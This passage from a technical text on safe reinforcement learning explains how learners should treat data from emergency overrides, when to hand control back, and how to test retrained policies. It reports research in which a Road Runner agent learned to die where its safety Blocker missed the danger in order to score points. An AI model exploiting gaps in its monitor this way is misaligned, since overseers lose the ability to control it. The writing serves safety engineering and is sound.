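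**Penalty.** A target of −20 teaches the policy that its last action was a serious mistake. *Safe Reinforcement Learning Using Advantage-Based Intervention* (2021) uses a milder version, in which every override leads to a final state with a reward of zero or less. The required size of the penalty depends on how long before the takeover the real mistake happened. *Safe Reinforcement Learning by Imagining the Near Future* (2022) looks for a penalty large enough that every action leading to an unsafe state is worth less than every safe one.

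For the rover, suppose that rewards lie between 0 and 1 and that $H$ steps pass between the mistake and the penalty $P$. The mistake can earn up to $10(1 - 0.9^H)$ in the meantime, and a safe action earns at least 0. The mistake is certain to be the worse choice only if

$$0.9^H P > 10\,(1 - 0.9^H), \qquad \text{so} \qquad P > 10\,(0.9^{-H} - 1).$$

A penalty of 20 covers mistakes made up to ten steps, or one second, before takeover, because the penalty must exceed 18.7 at ten steps and 21.9 at 11. Covering mistakes made three seconds before takeover would require a penalty of 226.

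A late takeover also makes the learning code attribute the mistake to the wrong step. Pronovost and colleagues tested a method that learns only to avoid interventions. Its success rate was 62% when the interventions came immediately and 1% when they came 32 steps late. Their own method, which also keeps the policy close to an earlier version, stayed at 99%.

Daneshmand and colleagues use a fourth target, which waits for the outcome. If the recovery lasts $k$ steps, earns $G$ and ends with the policy back in control in state $s_{t+k}$, the state at takeover has the value

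$$V(s_t) = G + \gamma^k V(s_{t+k}).$$

If it fails, the value is $G$ alone, including any penalty for the failure. Suppose the rover earns nothing for five steps and then resumes in a state worth 10. The state at takeover is worth 0.9⁵ × 10 = 5.9, and the target for the last transition is 1 + 0.9 × 5.9 = 6.3. The policy learns that an override takes time. The formula is exact when the machine and the recovery controller are deterministic. It gives the value of the policy and the controller together, so the policy still has some incentive to avoid places with many overrides.

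If the record includes the reason for the takeover, the designer can choose how to handle each episode. Cutting the episode short suits a false alarm, and a penalty suits a danger that the policy caused and could have avoided. Treating the episode as ended is right only when the task is over, such as when a drone has come down by parachute.

### How deleted trips mislead

It may seem cleaner to delete every trip that included an override. Suppose the rover can take route A or a safe route worth 5. Route A pays 10 on 90% of trips and costs 100 on the 10% that end in an override. Its average is

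$$0.9 \times 10 - 0.1 \times 100 = -1.$$

Without the interrupted trips, the data contain only rewards of 10. Route A looks twice as good as the safe route, so the rover takes it every time. Each later override is also left out of the data, so the rover never corrects the mistake.

Deletion assumes that the interrupted trips would otherwise have gone like the rest. This is true if an operator pauses rovers at random to install software, but not if the monitor takes over because a trip is going wrong.

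Orseau and Armstrong warn against deleting interrupted histories in a footnote that refers to an example in *Removing interrupted histories doesn't debias*. An agent chooses between action $a$, worth $\gamma/3$, and action $b$, worth $\gamma/2$. Action $a$ sometimes leads to a state where an interruption always occurs. When the agent deletes those episodes, its estimate for $a$ doubles to $2\gamma/3$, so it switches to $a$ and is interrupted more often. The bias remains if the interruption occurs with a constant probability slightly below 1, so more exploration does not remove it.

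A freeze can cause the same error even if no one deletes a file. If the learner stops at takeover and never trains on how the trip ended, the cost of 100 is missing from its data. Cutting the episode short does not restore that cost, because the target then relies on the critic's estimate for a state, and the critic has never been trained on what follows that state. To estimate route A's cost correctly, the learner needs the total cost of each interrupted trip, but not the emergency controller's individual actions.

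### When several agents learn together

Deletion can be correct when several agents learn at once and each observes only its own actions. *Dynamic Safe Interruptibility for Decentralized Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (El Mhamdi, Guerraoui and colleagues, 2017) gives the example of two self-driving cars on a narrow road. Adam, in the front car, often brakes manually, but never when Bob's car is close behind, because he fears a collision. Bob's car learns to follow too closely, since this keeps Adam from slowing them both down. Bob never interrupts his own car, so a safely interruptible learning rule in each car would not be enough.

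Their proof uses a game in which two agents each pick 0 or 1 and get a reward of 1 if the picks match. Suppose the second agent normally picks 0 on 90% of turns, but on half of all turns an interruption forces it to pick 1. The first agent then estimates the average reward for picking 0 as 0.5 × 0.9 = 0.45. If it ignores the interrupted turns, its estimate is the correct 0.9.

El Mhamdi and colleagues prove that this works in general. If every learner drops each step on which an interruption affected any agent, the remaining updates follow the same probabilities as they would without interruptions. The theorem has several conditions:

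- After each step, every learner receives a signal that shows whether an interruption took place anywhere in the system.
- The learning rule is *neutral*, meaning that the probability of interruption affects neither the rule nor the contents of a record once the state and the actions are given. Q-learning qualifies, but ordinary Sarsa does not, because of the forced next action in its target.
- The agents try every action in every state infinitely often, even if only uninterrupted steps count. As in Orseau and Armstrong's proofs, the system must therefore ignore some interruptions.
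- The numbers of states and actions are finite, and each learner stores its values in a table.
- An interruption may depend on the current state but not on the result of the step.

Route A breaks the condition about results, because whether a trip disappears depends on how it went. El Mhamdi and colleagues similarly warn that if a learner removes all transitions into a state, it treats that state as unreachable. Under the theorem, the learner keeps the step that leads into the emergency and drops only the steps taken during it.

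A monitor that checks proposed actions causes another problem because it interrupts after the agents choose, whereas in the theorem the interruption signal arrives before they choose. Suppose a neighbouring rover proposes to speed up half the time and its monitor overrides every such proposal. Deleting the overridden steps leaves data in which the neighbour always slows down.

Deletion also discards more of the data as the group grows. If each of 20 rovers is under an override 5% of the time, independently of the others, only 0.95²⁰, or 36%, of the steps are free of interruptions. A single Q-learner with enough exploration doesn't need to delete anything, because its records contain the executed action. Agents that can observe one another's actions don't need to either.

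The guarantee covers individual learning steps, not whether the group will settle on a good joint policy. Interruptions can still make some states more common in the data and so favour one outcome over another. El Mhamdi and colleagues expect a neural-network learner to overfit the states that interruptions push it into. They suggest a replay buffer that draws more often on records from long after the last interruption, but they did not test one.

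## Learning from the emergency, during it or afterwards

Excluding override steps from training can protect a learner's estimates, but it also discards data the policy needs. A rover that drives well spends nearly all its time far from danger, so its training data contain very little about the last second before a collision. Emergencies supply those data, and they become rarer as the policy improves.

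In 2017, Saunders, Sastry and colleagues, in *Trial without Error*, estimated what this scarcity costs. A person watched an agent learn the video game Pong and blocked every move that would have taken its paddle into a forbidden zone. While the agent was still learning, one observation in 166 showed such a move. Once it had learned to stay out, the figure was about one in 100,000. The person needed 0.8 seconds per observation, so collecting 120 examples took

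$$0.8 \times 166 \times 120 \approx 16{,}000 \text{ seconds,}$$

or a little over four hours. With the experienced agent it would have taken about 110 days.

Phan and colleagues' simulated rover provides more direct evidence against a full freeze. Its policy improved more from about 71,000 updates during overrides than from 3 million extra samples of ordinary training.

Suppose the delivery rover's policy proposed to accelerate towards a pedestrian and the emergency controller braked. The designer can discard the record, penalise the proposal, train the policy to imitate the braking, or retrain the policy offline and review the new version before release. Penalties and imitation can change the policy while the emergency controller is still driving.

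### When nothing corrects a rejected proposal

Discarding the record is suitable when the takeover had nothing to do with the policy's behaviour, as when an operator pauses the rover to install software, or when the record is false, as when a sensor has slipped. If the takeover did depend on the policy's behaviour, discarding the record biases the learner, as in the example of route A, and can leave a bad proposal uncorrected.

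Goodall and Belardinelli (2026) warn in *RECREG* that a policy can get stuck on an unsafe action if the monitor misses the danger early in training and the action earns a high reward. The policy may keep proposing that action even after the monitor improves and rejects it every time.

Suppose the rover once passed very close to a pedestrian, and its critic now assigns a value of 12 to passing that close and 6 to braking. If the learner stores only executed actions, each override adds a record of braking and leaves the 12 unchanged. RECREG trains on the executed action too, but it also moves the value of the rejected proposal towards zero. With a learning rate of 0.1, seven rejections reduce that value to 12 × 0.9⁷ = 5.7, so braking becomes the higher-valued action.

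Zero works as a penalty only if ordinary rewards are never negative, as Goodall and Belardinelli assume. On Phan and colleagues' rover, almost every step has a negative reward because the designers subtract points for the remaining distance to the target. Giving a rejected proposal a value of zero would therefore often make it look better than driving.

The evidence that policies get stuck comes from an earlier paper, *Leveraging Approximate Model-based Shielding for Probabilistic Safety Guarantees in Continuous Environments* (Goodall and Belardinelli, 2024). In simulated navigation tasks, the policy proposed a direct route through a hazard and the backup controller braked, so the two could "continuously fight for control". The paper hypothesizes that this conflict explains why returns varied widely between runs. Training became more stable when the policy received penalties.

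In the 2026 experiments on small tasks, RECREG met its safety targets in almost all cases. It balanced safety and reward more reliably than Recovery RL, an older method that treats the proposed action as if it had been executed. But RECREG also defines its safe region differently, so the comparison does not show how much the corrective update contributed.

### Penalties and forgetting

Penalising the proposal assumes that the record shows which action was wrong and that the policy won't forget the penalty. Experiments by Saunders and colleagues show how a policy can forget.

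In their method, a person watches the agent for about four and a half hours, replaces each catastrophic action with a safe one, and penalizes the agent. A neural network called the Blocker then learns to imitate the person's decisions and takes over as the monitor. The researchers chose simple catastrophes for two games, Pong and Space Invaders, and the agents completed training without causing any. Agents without oversight caused more than 10,000 in each game. In a shorter 2018 version of the paper, Saunders and colleagues estimate that supervising the whole Space Invaders run would have taken 125 hours, compared with 4 hours of labelling.

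For comparison, the researchers stopped blocking other agents after the human phase but kept penalising them. In Pong, the penalty was larger than anything the agent could earn in a game, yet the catastrophes never stopped. To find out why, the researchers counted how many catastrophic actions a trained agent still attempted per game, with learning on and with learning off. The table gives the counts.

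| How the policy chooses | Learning on | Learning off |
|---|---|---|
| Draws actions at random from its probabilities | 0.012 | 0.003 |
| Always takes the most probable action | 0.079 | 0 |

Most of the attempts therefore came from continued learning. Once an agent avoids a mistake, its new data contain no examples of that mistake, and later updates can gradually erase what it learned. Even after the agent had mastered Pong, the probability it gave to a catastrophic action swung between one in a billion and three in ten.

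This is evidence for freezing a policy that has finished learning, but not for freezing it only during overrides. The agent forgot during ordinary play, and it relearned from the penalties for blocked attempts. If updates had been frozen only during overrides, the agent would still have forgotten but could not have learned from those penalties.

A learner can reduce forgetting by continuing to train on old emergency records. The Pong agent could not do this because it learned only from its most recent steps. The Space Invaders agent had a replay buffer of a million records, but its penalised version still caused catastrophes. However, its software limited every penalty to 1 point, so the penalty may have been too small.

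The third game, Road Runner, had more varied catastrophes. Blocking reduced deaths from 0.005 to 0.0001 per frame but did not eliminate them. An earlier Blocker had worked well until about 16 million frames into training. The agent then learned to wait in the top right corner of the screen and die there, where the Blocker didn't detect the danger. Dying let it repeat an easy level and score more points. A penalty can't correct a mistake that the monitor misses, and a policy that is still learning may exploit such gaps.

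### Emergency stops without a stated reason

An operator who presses an emergency stop leaves even less information. The rover may have been going too fast, too close to someone or on the wrong street, but the record contains only the time the operator pressed the button. Pronovost and colleagues point out in their February 2026 study that a stop rules out one behaviour without indicating what to do instead.

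In one test, a simulated lunar lander was stopped whenever it descended too fast near the ground. A method that learned only to avoid stops kept the lander away from the ground altogether. Similarly, a rover could avoid every stop by staying parked.

Pronovost and colleagues' own method, RIFT, also charges the policy for departing from an earlier version, $\pi_0$. It maximises

$$\mathbb{E}\left[\sum_t \gamma^t \Big(-\phi(s_t,a_t) - \omega\, D_{KL}\big(\pi(s_t)\,\|\,\pi_0(s_t)\big)\Big)\right],$$

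where $\phi$ is the probability of a stop, $D_{KL}$ measures how far the two policies' action probabilities differ, and $\omega$ sets the weight of that difference. Suppose the earlier policy drives on with probability 0.9 on a clear street and stops with probability 0.1. For a policy that always stops there, $D_{KL}$ is ln(1/0.1) = 2.3. With $\omega$ at 0.05, parking costs about 0.12 per step. If ordinary driving leads to one emergency stop every 100 steps, it costs only 0.01 per step, so the rover keeps driving.

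RIFT assumes that the earlier policy already contains useful task knowledge. The researchers tested this assumption with an earlier policy trained only to avoid stops. That policy succeeded in nearly half of its runs, and RIFT hardly changed its success rate. Training only to avoid stops worked well when the stops were highly informative, for instance when they followed any action clearly worse than the expert's. All the experts were simulated, so the study does not show how well RIFT handles human operators who stop a machine for different reasons.

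### Updates only during the override

Phan and colleagues' Neural Simplex Architecture updates the policy only during overrides. The policy keeps proposing actions in shadow mode, and the architecture tests each one in a simulator, so the learner doesn't have to infer which action was wrong.

The system adds random noise to each proposal before simulating it. This lets the learner explore more actions at no risk, because the wheels never execute them. The reward is −20,000 if the action would have triggered a takeover and 10,000 if it would have reached the target. Otherwise the reward is a small penalty that grows with the rover's distance from the target. The learner stores the result and makes an update.

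The rover follows the emergency controller's action after each of these records, so they do not form a continuous drive. DDPG, the off-policy learner in this design, can still use them because each update needs only a state, an action, a reward and the next state. Phan and colleagues also filled the buffer at the start with the million records from initial training, which made the early updates more stable.

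The results date from 2019. After 5 million steps of initial training, the researchers ran the system 10,000 times. The emergency controller took over in 456 of those runs, for a total of 70,974 steps, with one update per step. The researchers then tested four versions of the policy without the emergency controller, each from the same 1,000 starting states.

| Updates during overrides | Runs that trigger a takeover | Runs that time out | Runs that reach the target | Average return |
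|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 100 | 35 | 865 | −9,137 |
| 20,000 | 79 | 49 | 872 | −9,969 |
| 50,000 | 43 | 50 | 907 | −5,315 |
| 71,000 | 8 | 22 | 970 | −684 |

The final policy was much better, but emergency data were only part of the reason. The system also recorded the policy's proposals during ordinary driving. At roughly 140 steps per run, 10,000 runs produce about 1.4 million records, and only about 5% came from overrides. The obstacles were also in the same places during training and testing.

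The results also don't show that the updates had to happen during the emergency. On average, a run with a takeover included 156 steps under the emergency controller, and therefore 156 updates. The first 20,000 updates reduced takeovers only from 100 to 79 per 1,000 runs, so the updates from a single override probably changed little before the learner regained control. The learner could have stored the records and made the same updates later.

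A very poor policy may improve faster. Phan and colleagues deliberately undertrained a policy for an artificial pancreas. It triggered a takeover in 250 of the first 400 runs and in none of the remaining 9,600. The paper reports only 61 updates, which is hard to reconcile with 250 runs that should each have produced at least one.

The method also depends on an accurate simulator. In the rover study, the simulator and the simulated rover followed the same equations, so the predictions were always right. A real rover's brakes might deliver only 0.8 metres per second squared on wet pavement, half of what the simulator assumes. At its top speed of 0.8 metres per second, the rover would then need 0.4 metres to stop. With the margin of 0.21 metres, the recoverable region would end 0.61 metres from an obstacle, but the simulator would put the edge at 0.41. If the policy proposed to hold top speed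 with 0.5 metres to go, the simulator would predict a distance of 0.42 metres one step later and accept the action. The learner would treat this as normal driving instead of recording a loss of 20,000. A monitor that relied on the same simulator would also fail to brake in time.

The computing load is another difficulty. In each tenth of a second, the rover has to run the policy, the simulator and an update as well as the monitor and the emergency controller. The emergency controller must have priority, so on a small computer the updates may have to wait anyway.

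### The emergency controller as a teacher

Imitation makes sense only if the emergency controller's action is also good for the task. A controller that only brakes would teach the rover to stop in front of obstacles it could have driven around. Phan and colleagues rejected imitation because it might reduce performance, and their pendulum policies trained on substituted actions failed every test.

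Imitation is more promising when the emergency controller can do more than stop the machine. *Simplex-enabled Safe Continual Learning Machine* (Cao, Mao and colleagues, 2024) uses a controller that calculates its actions from a physics model and steers the machine back to a safe state. These actions replace the policy's unsafe ones in the replay buffer. The learner stores each with the reward it earned, so the policy can still learn to prefer a better action.

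In this design, the policy's command is the sum of a learned part and a fixed part from a physics model. Only the learned part can change, so the record has to contain the emergency controller's command minus the fixed part. If the emergency controller commands 5 and the fixed part would have contributed 3, then 2 is recorded as the correct output for the learned part.

The researchers tested the design on a real four-legged robot. They had trained its policy in simulation to walk at 0.6 metres per second, then commanded the real robot to walk at 0.35. The policy alone did not keep the robot within its safety limits, but the complete system did from the first session. After 20 sessions of 15 seconds each, or five minutes in total, the researchers switched off the emergency controller and the robot still walked safely. The evidence for this last step is a video demonstration, which gives no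 failure rate.

Later versions made the emergency controller better at handling changes in the ground. *Runtime Learning of Quadruped Robots in Wild Environments* (Cai, Mao and colleagues, 2025) updated the controller's physics model from the latest sensor readings. On a simulated course over rough terrain, the emergency controller alone took 59.3 seconds. After 4,500 training episodes, the learned policy took 45.4 seconds and used 24% less energy, so it had done more than copy the emergency controller.

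An earlier version of the policy, trained for 1,500 episodes, still hit an obstacle. The safety limits in this experiment applied only to the robot's speed and body height, so the guarantee did not cover collisions. Cai and colleagues also warn that an unsafe teacher would mislead the policy. A teacher that cannot return the robot to normal conditions would keep control, and the policy would get little chance to learn the task.

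Mao, Cai and Sha (2025), in *Real-DRL*, keep the teacher's records in a separate buffer. The number of records that each training batch of size $L$ takes from that buffer is

$$\min\{L,\ \lceil L\,(\rho_1 V(s) + \rho_2) \rceil\}.$$

Here $V(s)$ rises from 0 at the centre of the safe region to 1 near its edge, and the designer chooses $\rho_1$ and $\rho_2$. With $L = 5$, $\rho_1 = 1$ and $\rho_2 = 0$, a state with $V = 0.3$ gives two teacher records and three ordinary ones. At $V = 1$, all five come from the teacher.

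The learner therefore concentrates on past emergencies when the machine is close to a new one. But in Saunders and colleagues' experiment, forgetting happened during long periods without a catastrophe. Setting $\rho_2$ above zero would keep a fixed share of emergency records in the batches during such periods.

On a real four-legged robot, Real-DRL again learned to walk safely without its teacher within 20 sessions of 15 seconds each. With the teacher available, the system kept the robot safe when it was kicked, pushed from the side, or had a weight of about 4 pounds suddenly dropped onto its back. On a cart-pole, the policy learned faster and more stably when it could use the teacher's records.

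In simulation, the Real-DRL robot finished a course in 45.3 seconds, compared with 55.5 seconds for the teacher alone, while a robot with a Neural Simplex system hit an obstacle. The comparison may be unfair to Neural Simplex, because Mao and colleagues describe it as treating the learned policy as a black box, although Phan and colleagues designed it mainly to retrain that policy.

The teacher's safety proof assumes that the error in its physics model stays within a limit. Mao and colleagues add a check that estimates this error during operation and compensates when it exceeds the limit. They also run the learner on a graphics processor and the teacher on the main processor. The 2024 system recalculated the teacher's control rule continuously in parallel, so a result was ready at takeover. Each calculation took 0.01 to 0.04 seconds on a desktop computer.

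### Retraining offline and reviewing the result

Engineers who retrain offline assume that the rover can manage with its current policy for a while and that tests will expose a bad new version, but they gain time to find out why the emergency happened. They can also check the simulator against the record, which shows how quickly the rover actually stopped.

Phan and colleagues' results illustrate why a review is worthwhile. After 20,000 updates, their policy triggered fewer takeovers than before, but it timed out more often and its average return was lower. An engineer who looked only at takeovers would have approved that version, although a test of the whole task would have raised doubts. Further training produced a version that was better on all three measures.

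Saunders and colleagues carried out a small review of this kind when they repaired the Road Runner Blocker, although it concerned the monitor instead of the policy. They went through the Blocker's 20,000 training frames, spent 20 minutes correcting wrong labels, and retrained it. The average death rate fell from 0.002 to 0.0001 per frame.

Waiting for a review is a poor choice when the machine has changed, as when an aircraft is damaged in flight. Offline retraining also doesn't show what a rejected proposal would have done, so engineers still need penalties or a simulator.

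### Choosing how to use the record

If a rover can wait safely, engineers should by default freeze the policy during the override, keep the record, and retrain offline with a review. Phan and colleagues' results support this, because each override contributed few updates and one intermediate version had a lower return than the original. Updating during the override makes sense if the machine has changed and cannot wait, as on the NF-15B. If those updates use simulated outcomes, engineers must first check the simulator against the real machine and make sure the learner can't delay the emergency controller.

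The designer should discard a record only if it is false or if the policy had no influence on the takeover. In other cases, deleting the record can make a dangerous choice look good, as with route A. Goodall and Belardinelli's work also suggests that a rejected proposal may need its own correction.

A penalty is appropriate when the monitor immediately rejected a particular proposal. If a stop came late or without a reason, the retraining should also keep the policy close to its earlier version. In tests by Pronovost and colleagues, simple avoidance worked worse when the stops came late, while RIFT was robust to the delay. The penalised records should stay in later training batches, because the Pong agent forgot its penalties during ordinary play.

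The emergency controller's actions are worth learning from if it can also bring the machine back to its task, as it did with the four-legged robots. The learner should store those actions with their rewards, so that the policy can improve on them. If the controller can only brake, the designer should instead penalize the policy for its rejected proposals. This worked on the pendulum, where training on the substituted actions failed.

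## Returning control to the policy and restarting its updates

Ending an override requires separate decisions about when the task policy may act again and when it may learn again. A rover with a broken parcel sensor can drive home safely, but its rewards would be wrong, so its updates should stay off. If a rover has stopped in front of a wall, its policy can't have control back yet, but the learner could train on old records while the rover waits.

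### The order of the two steps

Supervision is easiest if engineers return control to the policy first and keep its weights frozen for a trial period, such as ten minutes of driving without another override. If the rover misbehaves in that time, they know exactly which version of the policy was driving. An on-policy learner loses little by waiting, because it can train on records of the frozen policy's own actions when updates resume.

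Phan and colleagues use the opposite order. They update the policy only during the override, so a new policy regains control. This suits a machine that has changed so much that the old policy can't control it. Returning control and restarting updates at the same time takes the least code, but if the driving then gets worse, engineers can't tell whether a bad update or a difficult starting position caused it.

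Before updates restart, the sensors that supply the state and the reward must be working. The learner should also discard any queued update that it computed for a different version of the weights.

### Why returning takes more room than taking over

At top speed, the emergency controller on Phan and colleagues' rover takes control when the rover is 0.41 metres from an obstacle. The simplest rule for returning control would reverse the takeover rule and hand control back as soon as the policy proposes an acceptable action.

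Suppose the rover has stopped 0.25 metres from a wall and the policy outputs full acceleration towards it. The rover could still recover after one step, so the monitor returns control to the policy. The rover could not recover after a second step, so the emergency controller takes over again and stops it. This cycle then repeats once. In 0.4 seconds, control has switched four times and the rover has moved 3 centimetres.

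Phan and colleagues therefore add the distance the rover could cover in $m$ steps at top speed. With $m = 5$ and steps of a tenth of a second, the return distance is

$$5 \times 0.8 \times 0.1 + 0.41 = 0.81 \text{ metres.}$$

Even if the policy then drives straight at the wall at top speed, the monitor accepts five proposals before it has to reject one, so the policy keeps control for at least half a second.

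Braking cannot move the rover from 0.25 to 0.81 metres away from an obstacle, so the emergency controller in this study stops the rover, turns it to a randomly chosen safe heading and drives it away until the return condition holds. A controller that only brakes has to wait until the obstacle moves or an operator helps.

Phan and colleagues stress that the return condition doesn't affect safety, because the monitor still checks every proposal. Research on switching between controllers seems to contradict this. Abbaszadeh Chekan, Etesami and Langbort (2026) warn in *Regret-Guaranteed Safe Switching* that rapid switching can make a system's state explode even if each controller keeps the system stable on its own.

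For example, let $x$ and $y$ measure how far a machine is from normal. In each step, one controller changes them to $0.5x + 2y$ and $0.5y$, and the other changes them to $0.5x$ and $2x + 0.5y$. Either controller alone eventually brings both numbers to zero, but alternating at every step multiplies the deviations by about 4.5 every two steps. If each controller runs for five steps at a time, the deviations shrink by about 60% per ten-step cycle.

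The two claims are compatible. A correct monitor would interrupt this growth before the machine left the recoverable region. But no monitor has a perfect model of the machine, and each switch near the edge of the region is another chance for an error to cause harm.

Engineers call the minimum time under one controller the *dwell time*. The 2025 parcel robot of Jäger and colleagues returns control only after the fallback controller has acted for the full dwell time and the next predicted state is safe. A fixed time may be too long for a small disturbance. Jäger, Friedrich and colleagues (2026), in *Context-dependent Runtime Construction of Safe Regions of Attraction from Design-Time Identification*, replaced it with a condition on the robot's position and heading:

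$$V(x) \le \alpha c.$$

$V$ is a Lyapunov function for the fallback controller, $c$ marks the edge of a small region in which engineers have proved that $V$ decreases, and $\alpha$ shrinks that region. In simulation, setting $\alpha$ to 0.8, 0.9 or 1 made no systematic difference. The researchers attribute this to the symmetry of the safe regions in their task, so the extra margin may matter on other machines.

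### Distance, look-ahead or a person

A distance margin needs only a sensor reading, and it stays valid when the policy's weights change. However, Phan and colleagues' version uses the nearest obstacle in any direction. A rover with a wall half a metre behind it must keep waiting, even though its policy would drive away safely.

For their pendulum and artificial pancreas, Phan and colleagues instead had the monitor simulate the policy for several steps (ten for the pancreas) and return control only if none of the policy's proposed actions would trigger a takeover. *Safe Reinforcement Learning for Legged Locomotion* (2022) describes a similar rule for walking robots. Such a rule keeps a policy from regaining control when it is about to repeat its mistake. The simulation must use the version of the policy that will act, so an update during the override invalidates any earlier result.

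The reliability of a look-ahead depends on the accuracy of its model. When Jäger and colleagues simulated their robot with the same equations their monitor used, predicting one step ahead kept the robot within 1 metre of its path. On the real robot, with injected faults, it strayed by up to 11 metres with one-step prediction. Predicting 15 steps ahead, or 0.75 seconds, kept it within 0.69 metres of its path in every set-up. The monitor used these predictions to trigger takeovers, but a rule for returning control would have the same errors if it used the same model.

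In the original Simplex architecture, the rejected controller stayed off until a person re-enabled it. A person can investigate causes that the other two rules miss, such as a collision or a slipped sensor, but manual review is slow and expensive for a fleet with many brief overrides. It is sensible for the system to return control automatically after a short override with a known cause, and to wait for a person after an impact, a sensor fault or several overrides in the same place.

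### Sudden jumps in the command

In *Dynamic-Weighted Simplex Strategy for Learning Enabled Cyber Physical Systems*, Ramakrishna, Harstell and colleagues (2019) cite a pacemaker whose two controllers command 65 and 120 beats per minute. Switching instantly between them can make the patient dizzy, so they propose blending the two commands. If the second controller's share of the blend, $w$, rises from 0 to 1 in ten equal steps, the pacemaker's rate changes by 5.5 beats per minute at each step.

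On a small model car, blending reduced departures from the track by 60% compared with a neural network driving alone. The blended system also had a second controller, so this result doesn't show how much the smoothness contributed. Ramakrishna and colleagues recommend the method only for limits that a system may occasionally break.

Blending is easier to justify at hand-back than at takeover because the machine has more safety margin, but the monitor still has to check the blended action. Updates should stay frozen until the task policy's share reaches 1, because before that the machine executes a different action from the one the policy proposes.

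*An Agency-Transferring Model-Free Policy Enhancement Technique* (2026) describes another gradual method, which transfers control from a baseline policy to a learner on a probabilistic schedule during training. The method offers no safety guarantee and leaves the learner without a baseline at the end, so it doesn't replace an emergency controller.

### Out-of-date internal state

A speed controller's integrator may have wound up during the override. Engineers can avoid a jump by setting its stored command $I$ so that the first new command equals the last executed one:

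$$I = u_{executed} - K_p e.$$

$K_p e$ is the part of the command that responds to the current error. With an error of 2 metres per second, a gain of 0.5 and a rover at rest, $I$ is −1, so the command starts at zero and builds up gradually.

A recurrent policy that kept receiving live readings in shadow mode needs no special treatment if its weights are unchanged. If the weights have changed, its internal state was computed with the old weights, so the system should reset that state and run the last few seconds of valid readings through the new weights before the policy acts. After a sensor fault, the system should wait for new readings.

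Many robot policies compute a *chunk* of several actions at once and execute them in order. A chunk left over from before the override no longer fits the scene, so the system should delete it. In the tests for *Teaching Vision-Language-Action Models to Stop Safely* (2026), the policy that takes over always starts with a newly computed chunk.

The policy may also need to know which parts of the task are finished. *Profiling a Frontier Agent with EBench* (2026) describes an AI agent that hands parts of a task to a learned robot policy. The policy receives the same instruction each time, with no record of completed stages, and can undo finished work. Similarly, a delivery rover could set off again with a parcel that an operator meant it to leave behind.

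### Unfamiliar starting positions

An override can leave the machine in a position its policy has rarely encountered, such as at an angle across a kerb. Liu, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *LIBERO-RECOVER*, tested six robot policies from simulated scenes in which an earlier attempt had failed. All six succeeded less than half as often as usual. When the robot only had to retry the same action, the highest success rate on any group of tasks was 57%. When it first had to clear an obstruction, the highest was 12%.

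Success also fell as the chunks grew from 4 to 32 actions, because the robot looked at the scene less often. A policy should therefore use short chunks just after hand-back. It helps more if the emergency controller first brings the machine to a familiar position, such as the middle of the pavement, facing along the route.

### Testing a changed policy

Gao, Gautam and colleagues (2026), in *Physical AI*, treat releasing new weights and activating them on a robot as separate steps. The weights need validation before release. A server can then send the approved weights to a rover, which installs them only when it is standing still.

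To find out what a new policy would do in a recorded emergency, engineers need a simulator that can restore the recorded state and let the policy act from there. The tests should include emergencies that the policy did not train on, because a policy can memorise a single case.

Li, Yan and colleagues (2026), in *FailPoint-X*, used this approach for a simulated robot arm. They collected one policy's failures, had a person take over at some of them, and trained the policy on the successful recoveries. They then restarted it from 240 other failures. Its recovery rate was 29.4 percentage points higher than that of a policy that had received the same number of updates on ordinary demonstrations. But its success rate from normal starting positions was 30 points lower than the original policy's.

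Mixing ordinary demonstrations into the training reduced that loss to 16.5 points but also reduced recoveries. Under a stricter time limit, the loss was almost the same with mixing (30.9 points) as without it (33.2 points). Liu and colleagues also trained two policies on a mixture of recoveries and demonstrations. Ordinary performance changed by at most 3 points, but recovery improved by only 0 to 7 points. Replaying only emergencies would have missed the loss in *FailPoint-X*, so the tests also need to include ordinary trips.

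**Testing with and without the monitor.** Running the policy alone in a simulator shows how often it proposes a dangerous action. Running it with its monitor and emergency controller shows whether the whole system can finish the job. Stolz, Lüntzel and colleagues found in *Keeping Shielded Data-Driven Controllers Safe Under System Evolution via Model Consistency* (2026) that the share of corrected actions can be misleading. In some of their tests it rose while the vehicle reached its goal at least as often as before. They recommend combining several measures.

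**Comparing with the checkpoint.** The policy and the checkpoint should start from the same states, with enough runs to tell a real difference from luck. For example, takeovers fell from 100 to 79 after Phan and colleagues' first 20,000 updates, but if the runs were independent, chance alone would produce a difference that large about one time in ten.

**Releasing in stages.** The new version can first run in shadow mode, then drive one rover, then part of the fleet. In shadow mode it proposes actions while another controller drives, which reveals bad proposals but not where following a series of proposals would lead. The length of the next stage depends on how rare overrides are. If the old version needed one every 20 hours, 60 hours without any would show with 95% confidence that the new version needs overrides less often, assuming that they occur independently at a constant rate.

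Engineers should set the rollback rule before the release, for example a maximum number of overrides per hour and a minimum number of completed deliveries. If the policy breaks either limit, the rover stops, loads the complete checkpoint and keeps its updates frozen. Updates shouldn't restart until someone has found the cause, because the same records could teach the policy the same mistake. A rollback won't help if the brakes have worn out, because the restored policy learned to drive with good brakes.

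### Updates within a certified region

Repeating all these tests after each update is impractical for a policy that changes many times an hour. *SAFEADAPT* (Anisimov, Belardinelli and Wicker, 2026) proposes calculating in advance how far the weights can move without making the policy unsafe.

Their method, SafeAdapt, starts with a list of every state in which at least one action is unsafe, along with the safe actions there. It then looks for a large box around the current weights $\theta$,

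$$\theta_i - \alpha_i \le \theta'_i \le \theta_i + \alpha_i,$$

in which every policy $\theta'$ prefers a safe action in all the listed states. To check a box, the method calculates the range of outputs that the network could produce with any weights inside it.

The check uses the combined probability of the safe actions. If $M$ safe actions together have a probability above $M/(M+1)$, at least one of them has a probability above $1/(M+1)$. The unsafe actions together have less than $1/(M+1)$, so none of them can be the most probable. With three safe actions, the threshold is 0.75.

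After each ordinary learning step, SafeAdapt moves any weight that has left the box back to the nearest edge. If a weight of 0.40 may change by at most 0.05 and an update raises it to 0.48, the method resets it to 0.45.

Anisimov and colleagues tested this on Frozen Lake, a game in which an agent must cross a small grid without falling into holes. The agent learned one layout and then adapted to another. The table compares SafeAdapt with ordinary training and with elastic weight consolidation (EWC), which penalises changes to weights that mattered for the first layout. The figures are averages over ten training runs on a 16-square grid.

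| Method | Safe choices next to the old holes | Safe trips on the old layout | Reward on the new layout |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary training | 88% | 10% | 1.00 |
| EWC | 94% | 60% | 1.00 |
| SafeAdapt | 100% | 100% | 1.00 |

In a second game, all of SafeAdapt's choices in the listed states were again safe, compared with 93% for the other two methods. All three still completed every trip on the old layout safely, because the other two methods' mistakes were in places the agent did not visit. On Frozen Lake grids of up to 64 squares, SafeAdapt stayed safe on the old layout, but its performance on the new one dropped modestly at the largest size.

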